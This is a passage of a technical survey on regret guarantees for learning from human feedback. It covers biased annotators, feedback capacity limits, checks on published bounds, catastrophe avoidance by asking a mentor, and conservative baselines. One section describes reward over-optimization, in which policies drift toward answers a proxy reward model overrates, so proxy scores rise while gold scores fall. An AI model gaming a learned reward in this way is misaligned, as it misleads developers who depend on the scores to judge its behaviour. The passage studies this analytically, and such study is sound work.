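If everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is allowed to give it every time, ρ and the shortfall are both zero. With B = 4.6 and ρ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.07.

The researchers tested their algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with their algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93% of its benchmark utility instead of 78%. Because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment doesn't test whether people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the guarantee assumes.

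### Sources that err systematically

Annotators, experts and automated judges can all be consistently wrong in the same direction. The learner can correct for random mistakes that occur at a known rate, but not for a bias of unknown direction and size.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, relate regret to the total size of these errors. In each of T episodes (the paper writes K), the learner's policy and a fixed reference policy each produce a trajectory, and M sources each report which one they prefer. Let p_t be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's trajectory, and let p_t(m) be the probability that source m does. Every source has to stay within an error budget ω:

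Σ_t |p_t(m) − p_t| ≤ ω.

Regret is the best policy's win rate against the reference policy minus the learner's, summed over episodes, with both win rates determined by the ideal judge.

Suppose the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, and rewards are linear in d features. Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

d·sqrt(T/M) + d·ω,

up to logarithmic factors. More sources reduce the first term because their random mistakes average out. They don't reduce the second term, because all the sources may share the same bias. If the learner also has to find out how the environment responds, the bound has a further term of order sqrt(T). This term doesn't shrink with M either, since ten judges of one trajectory provide no more experience of the environment than one judge does.

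No algorithm can do much better. Shi and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least of order sqrt(T/M) or ω, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors and never more than T. The proof for ω is the two-world argument with two actions and D = ω/T (but at most 1/4):

1. In the first world, the ideal judge prefers action 1 to the reference policy with probability 1/2 + D, and action 2 with probability 1/2.
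2. In the second world, the two actions swap roles.
3. In both worlds, every source ignores what it sees and tosses a fair coin.

A source's error is D when the learner takes the better action and zero otherwise, so its total error is at most DT, which is within the budget. The labels are coin tosses in both worlds, so the learner can't use them to tell the worlds apart, and its regret is at least DT/2 in one of them. With T = 10,000 and ω = 500, D is 0.05 and the regret is at least 250, even with a million sources.

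A small bias is enough to cancel the benefit of more sources. With T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, going from one source to four lowers sqrt(T/M) from 100 to 50. If ω is also 50, bias adds as much regret as the random mistakes do, even though it averages only half a percentage point per episode. In general, the two terms are equal when the average bias is 1/sqrt(TM), so the longer the learner runs, the smaller the average bias needed to dominate its regret.

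A bias that never fades, such as a constant preference for long answers, makes ω proportional to T, and the guarantee allows regret to grow linearly with T. The budget ω also has to hold for whatever policies the learner plays. Because the learner could play the same policy in every episode, the error of a source with a fixed bias must average at most ω/T per comparison for any policy. This is a demanding assumption for human judges, whose biases don't shrink as the planned number of episodes grows.

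Regret also depends on how the learner combines the labels. Shi and colleagues show that a learner that weights all labels equally and treats their errors as pure noise can have regret of order ω·sqrt(T), up to a maximum of T, although the main step of their proof relies on earlier work on corrupted bandit problems. With T = 10,000 and ω = 50, that is 5,000, compared with about 100 for their own algorithm with four sources and d = 1. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about at the time, because a biased label does the most damage where the learner has little other data to set against it.

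The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω to set these weights. If the true ω is higher than the limit the developer assumed, the guarantee no longer applies. Shi and colleagues suggest a limit of sqrt(T/M), which leaves the order of the regret unchanged as long as the true ω is no larger.

### A fixed capacity for human feedback

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) proposes a more general limit, arguing that human feedback has a limited information capacity, which sets a minimum on a system's error that more labels can't lower. A person forms a judgement based on what she wants, then expresses it as a signal, and both steps can lose information. The capacity C is an upper limit on the average information that one signal provides about what she wants, calculated using natural logarithms.

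The lower bound uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can correctly guess one of N equally likely possibilities from a given amount of information. Suppose a person may have any of N goals. For each goal there is a suitable action with a loss of at most ε, and any action that doesn't match the goal has a loss of at least ε + Δ. Then the expected loss is at least

(ε + Δ)(1 − (C + ln 2)/ln N),

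or zero if this is negative. A yes/no verdict has a capacity of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. With 1,000 goals, ε = 0 and Δ = 1, a learner that gets one verdict has an expected loss of at least 0.80.

The theorem assumes that all N goals are equally likely, that the context contains no information about which one a person has, and that the learner acts on a single signal about the goal. The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome it. But the number is absent only because of the single-signal assumption. In the paper's model, each sample in a dataset has its own newly drawn goal, so the other samples contain no information about the current goal.

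This describes a system in which every request comes with a new and unrelated goal, and the person gives one signal about it. It doesn't describe a learner that asks many questions about the same goal. In that case n answers can provide up to nC of information, and the bound becomes

(ε + Δ)(1 − (nC + ln 2)/ln N).

With yes/no answers and 1,000 goals, the bound reaches zero at n = 9. Ten correct answers to well-chosen questions are enough to identify the goal, because they can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. If each answer is right only 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the learner can ask each of the ten questions 50 times and take the majority answer. The chance of getting any of the ten wrong is then below 0.2%. More rounds can therefore overcome the limit set by the bound when the goal stays the same.

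Better questions also help. The learner gains no information from a question whose answer it can already predict, and up to ln 2 nats from a yes/no question that splits the remaining goals in half. Richer answers, such as rankings, can provide more. A ranking of eight items has 40,320 possible values and could provide up to 10.6 nats, more than the 6.9 needed to identify one of 1,000 goals. A person may not be able to rank eight items that carefully, so Cao's point about limited human judgement is reasonable here. But a low capacity C per answer only means that the learner needs more answers, at least about (ln N)/C to identify one of N goals.

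Cao also gives an upper bound on the error, equal to the training error plus a term that depends on how much information the learned system contains about the data. The paper's limit on this information grows in proportion to the number of samples, so the added term can stay at or above about sqrt(C/2), which is 0.59 for yes/no verdicts. The error itself could still fall as data accumulate, even if the bound doesn't.

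If two goals lead people to give the same answers to every question the learner can ask, more rounds or questions do not help. The answers provide no information about which goal is right, so C is zero for that pair. This makes nC zero for every n, and the regret of DT/2 remains.

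## How to check a published guarantee before relying on it

A regret bound can be correct and still give a developer no reason to trust her system. She should check the benchmark, the size of the bound at a realistic number of rounds, the feedback model, whether the algorithm is feasible to run, and whether an average is the right quantity to bound. This order saves work because the first two checks need only the paper and a calculator, while the last depends on what the system will do after release.

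### The benchmark

The definition of regret should state what benchmark the learner is compared with, what units regret is measured in, and which of the answers the learner shows count toward it. Zero regret can mean very little if the benchmark is weak. For example, the greedy learner of Wu, Yang and colleagues is compared with the regularized optimum. If eta = 1, one answer has a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the reference policy gives the good answer 1% of the time, then the regularized optimum gives it 2.7% of the time. A learner that matches this benchmark has zero regret but gives a bad answer to more than 97% of prompts.

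A benchmark can also be weak because the comparison class is poor. If every policy in the class recommends a wrong dose to 5% of patients, a learner with no regret against the class may do so too.

### The size of the bound

When losses lie between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds can't exceed T, so a bound is informative only if it is below T. A bound of d sqrt(T) is below T only once T exceeds d², which is 1,000,000 rounds when d = 1,000. The bound guarantees an average regret of at most ε only after d²/ε² rounds, or 100 million for the same d and ε = 0.1. With an extra logarithmic factor, a bound of d sqrt(T) ln T is uninformative for the first 390 million rounds.

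Many papers give only the order of a bound, without its constant, and then this calculation is at best a rough guide. The online regret bound of Wu, Yang and colleagues is of this kind, but their result for a fixed dataset has explicit constants. As a reminder, it requires

6·eta·e^(2·eta + 1) · C · ln(N/δ)/ε

comparisons to get within ε of the regularized optimum. The table uses a million candidate reward functions (N), data that match the reference policy's answers (C = 1), a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05) and ε = 0.1. It also shows how far the reference policy can be from the optimum before any training, which follows from the formula for the optimum.

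| eta | Largest possible shortfall of the reference policy | Comparisons needed for a shortfall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 300 million |
| 10 | 0.67 | 13 trillion |
| 50 | 0.90 | 4 × 10⁴⁸ |

At eta = 1, 20,000 comparisons guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, but a developer who does nothing is already guaranteed at most 0.12. Lowering the guaranteed limit to 0.01 takes about 200,000 comparisons, which is feasible. At eta = 50, which is within the range reported for InstructGPT, the theorem has no practical use.

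These figures also assume favorable values of N and C. A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln N is about 11 billion, and the developer would need 13 trillion comparisons by the formula even at eta = 1. This count of settings is crude because many of them produce almost the same scores. A standard refinement counts only settings that differ noticeably, but the developer would then have to know how many there are.

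The paper defines C using the frequencies of answers in the dataset, so C is infinite if the reference policy could give an answer that the dataset lacks, which is always the case for a language model. The proof seems to need only the distribution that produced the data. If C is defined using that distribution instead, it is 1 when both answers in each pair come from the reference policy. If some answer is ten times less likely in both positions than under the reference policy, C is at least 100 and the requirement grows at least 100-fold.

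If a bound fails this check, the case for using the algorithm rests on experiments rather than on the theorem. The algorithm may still perform well, as the greedy learner did in simulations with six answers.

### The feedback model

Wu, Yang and colleagues also give a version of this result that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. With the same numbers and eta = 1, it requires 16 million comparisons instead of 20,000. If the Bradley-Terry assumption is true, it therefore reduces the number of comparisons required by a factor of about 800.

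A developer can test a guarantee that assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C with odds of about 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. Suppose 400 people compare A with C and only 75% prefer A. At the predicted rate of 88%, the standard error is less than 2 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The reward model then cannot be right about all three pairs, and neither can a guarantee that assumes it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two different goals can produce the same comparisons.

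The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is among the N candidates. If the candidates score answers only by length, tone and format, none of them can represent whether an answer is true, and more comparisons will only help the learner pick the best of the wrong candidates.

A more common violation is that RLHF optimizes the policy against the reward model's scores, so a regret guarantee for that step only bounds regret measured by those scores.

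### What happens when a learned reward is treated as the true one

Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of the reference policy's answers correctly and overrates the other 0.1% by 1. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.001. But its average error is 1 on a policy that gives only the overrated answers, and that policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Optimizing for high scores tends to move a policy towards the answers that the reward model overrates.

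*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled study from 2023 in which Gao and co-authors trained policies against one reward model, the proxy, and evaluated them with a stronger one, the gold model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, so the optimizer's regret measured by that score kept shrinking. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Developers call this pattern reward over-optimization.

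Wang and colleagues propose to choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over all plausible rewards. For a given prompt, let r̂(a) be the proxy score of answer a. A reward is plausible if its differences from r̂, added up over all answers without regard to sign, come to at most δ. The worst plausible reward puts the whole difference on one answer k that the policy rarely gives. This raises the reward of always giving k by δ, but raises the policy's own reward by only δπ(k). Worst-case regret is therefore

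max over k of [r̂(k) + δ(1 − π(k))] − Σ_a π(a) r̂(a).

An older approach, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), maximizes the worst-case reward instead. Suppose two answers have proxy scores of 1 and 0.8, and δ = 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of the first answer | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the proxy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Maximize worst-case reward | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
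| Minimize worst-case regret | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Maximizing the worst-case reward ignores the first answer's higher score and has even higher worst-case regret than trusting the proxy. Minimizing worst-case regret hedges but still favours the first answer. The choice of δ matters a great deal, because as δ grows, the regret-minimizing policy approaches an equal probability for every possible answer, which for a language model would be random text.

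Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, minimizing worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as DRO. But under that assumption, the best policy is to trust the proxy. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer their method to DRO, but the case for preferring it to ordinary training depends on their experiments.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, against a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Their method builds on GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores. It adds a bonus for high-scoring answers that have a low probability. The full version spreads the bonus over the sampled answers and increases the assumed error δ as the policy moves away from the initial model. A simpler version gives the whole bonus to one answer. The reported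 scores are improvements over the initial model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gold score | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM, a modified reward model | 0.87 | 2.90 |
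| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

InfoRM had the highest proxy score in the table and almost the lowest gold score, so the proxy was a poor guide to which method was best. At their best points, the policies had a divergence of 27 to 45 from the initial model. With a divergence of 32, a policy could give only answers that the initial model gives about once in 80 trillion attempts, which no test of the reward model on ordinary answers would cover.

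The lead of 0.16 over GRPO is promising but not strong evidence. The gold model is another reward model, and no people rated the answers. Wang and colleagues never trained on its scores, but they describe using a stronger reward model of this kind to set the initial δ and tune the other settings. A developer who has only the proxy can't do this, nor can she tell when the gold score has peaked. The researchers note that every method can deteriorate after moving too far from the initial model. Oddly, every rival method designed to prevent over-optimization did worse than GRPO and PPO, perhaps because its settings didn't suit this test.

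### Whether anyone can run the algorithm

Some algorithms with good guarantees have not been implemented. Wu, Yang and colleagues wanted to compare their greedy learner with an optimistic algorithm from 2024 for general preferences, but found it too computationally heavy and difficult to implement, so they used a substitute that samples a few answers and keeps the best one. Their simulations therefore provide little evidence about the algorithm with the earlier guarantee.

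The greedy learner is easier to run, but it too relies on a strong assumption, that after each comparison it can switch to the optimal policy for the new reward estimate. Finding that policy is a short calculation when there are only six answers, but for a language model it takes another round of training, which may not find the optimal policy because the problem is not convex.

Readers can also check whether the algorithm in the experiments is the one in the theorem. The exact results on worst-case regret cover a policy that can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. The model in the experiments was instead trained with an approximate bonus on a few sampled answers per prompt, so the theorem doesn't bound its worst-case regret.

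### Irreversible errors

The main objection to relying on regret bounds is that they limit an average, which can stay small even when a single error is disastrous. If losses lie between 0 and 1, one fatal error in a million rounds adds at most 0.000001 to average regret. Over those million rounds, a bound of order sqrt(T) would allow about a thousand such errors.

Regret also undercounts the damage from irreversible errors. Suppose an error in round 10 destroys the system, and every action has a loss of 1 from then on. The best fixed action in hindsight has the same losses in those rounds, because regret compares actions on the losses that actually occurred. Regret therefore stops growing after round 10, and the learner's average regret over a long run is close to zero.

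A bound on total regret also doesn't limit when the errors happen, so a learner that does well in testing can still make many errors afterwards. If the bound is 1,000 and the learner has a regret of 200 at the end of testing, it could still be wrong in each of the next 800 rounds without violating the bound.

Scaling the losses to reflect the true stakes doesn't help much, because the bound grows by the same factor. If one error can be as bad as 1,000 ordinary ones, a bound of sqrt(T) becomes 1,000 sqrt(T). The bound then allows average regret of 1,000/sqrt(T), which falls below one ordinary error per round only after a million rounds. At that point, it still allows 1,000 of the severe errors in total.

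### Low-stakes decisions

One reply is to use regret bounds only where the objection does not apply. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, assumes that decisions are low-stakes, meaning that no small number of them matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. Drafting routine emails probably meets this assumption, but running commands that can delete a company's records does not.

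The assumption also depends on how quickly people can correct the system. If it makes 1,000 decisions an hour and feedback takes a day to change its behaviour, it may repeat the same error 24,000 times before the feedback takes effect. The developer has to be able to tolerate all of those errors and keep collecting feedback after release, because new kinds of request can bring new errors.

### Learners that ask for help

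Where single errors do matter, the learner can ask someone who knows what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, which is the product of the probabilities for each round. The learner never sees these probabilities, but it can ask a mentor to show it what she would do. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus its own.

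Asking for help doesn't by itself prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks goes to zero, worst-case regret approaches 1, so a catastrophe is nearly certain even though the mentor would have avoided it. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in another. For example, with 10,000 sections, a wrong action might carry an average risk of 0.000025. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. About half its guesses are wrong, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

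They also give an algorithm whose total regret, not just its average, goes to zero while the share of rounds with questions does too. It runs a version of Hedge over possible mentor policies and asks for help in two cases: at random with a small probability, and whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. Hedge keeps the number of errors low, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the cost of each error low. The guarantee has three main conditions:

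1. The mentor is safe. If she avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 per round, her chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is below 0.00005. Regret then can't exceed 0.00005, however reckless the learner is.
2. An action that the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations. This fails if two drug names look alike to the learner and confusing them is fatal.
3. The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning.

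The rates depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Regret is of order T^(−1/(2n + 1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), up to logarithmic and other factors. The table ignores those factors and sets T to a million rounds.

| Features | Regret | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds. The algorithm also fails the check on running time. It keeps a weight for every policy in a list that approximates the class, and for a class of dimension 10 the list's length is bounded only by about 10⁷³. The theorem doesn't show that a system with many features is safe at realistic T. Its practical lesson is to design systems that follow what they have learned in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones.

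### Baseline constraints

A developer who already has an acceptable system can require a new one to do almost as well while it learns. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) study this requirement for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. They score each option by its probability of beating the best available option, so the highest score is 0.5. At all times, the total score of the better option in each pair must be at least 1 − α times the total score of a trusted baseline.

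Their algorithm for linear rewards keeps a safety budget. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and α = 0.05. Showing a pair that includes the baseline adds at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the budget. An exploratory pair whose regret is at most c adds at least

0.5 − c/4 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.12 − c/4.

If the only known bound on c is that it is at most 2, the learner must count this as a loss of 0.38 and needs 19 rounds with the baseline to offset one such pair. Once c is shown to be below 0.48, exploring adds no loss. In the rounds with the baseline, the learner picks the other option for the information it provides, since pairing the baseline with itself would be equally safe but uninformative.

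In simulations with 10,000 rounds and α = 0.05, averaged over 50 runs, an unconstrained learner's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The constrained learner's total score never fell below 99% of the baseline's, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. In a second setting, with more general rewards, the constraint multiplied regret by 2.69.

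The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the constraint holds from the first round on, but its regret bound is weak. With ten features, reward gaps of at most 2, 95% confidence and standard choices for the remaining constants, the bound for 10,000 rounds is at least 280,000, although regret can't exceed 20,000. Deb and colleagues therefore shrank the constrained learner's margins of uncertainty to 5% of what the theory requires. They acknowledge that the safety in their experiments is empirical, since the proof doesn't cover margins this small.

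The constraint also allows serious errors. It counts only the better option in each pair, so pairing a harmful answer with the baseline does not violate it. Because it applies to the running total, good rounds can offset bad ones. In the example, the budget after 10,000 rounds with the baseline is 200, which allows more than 500 consecutive rounds in which both options are about as bad as possible. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version that every pair would have to meet.
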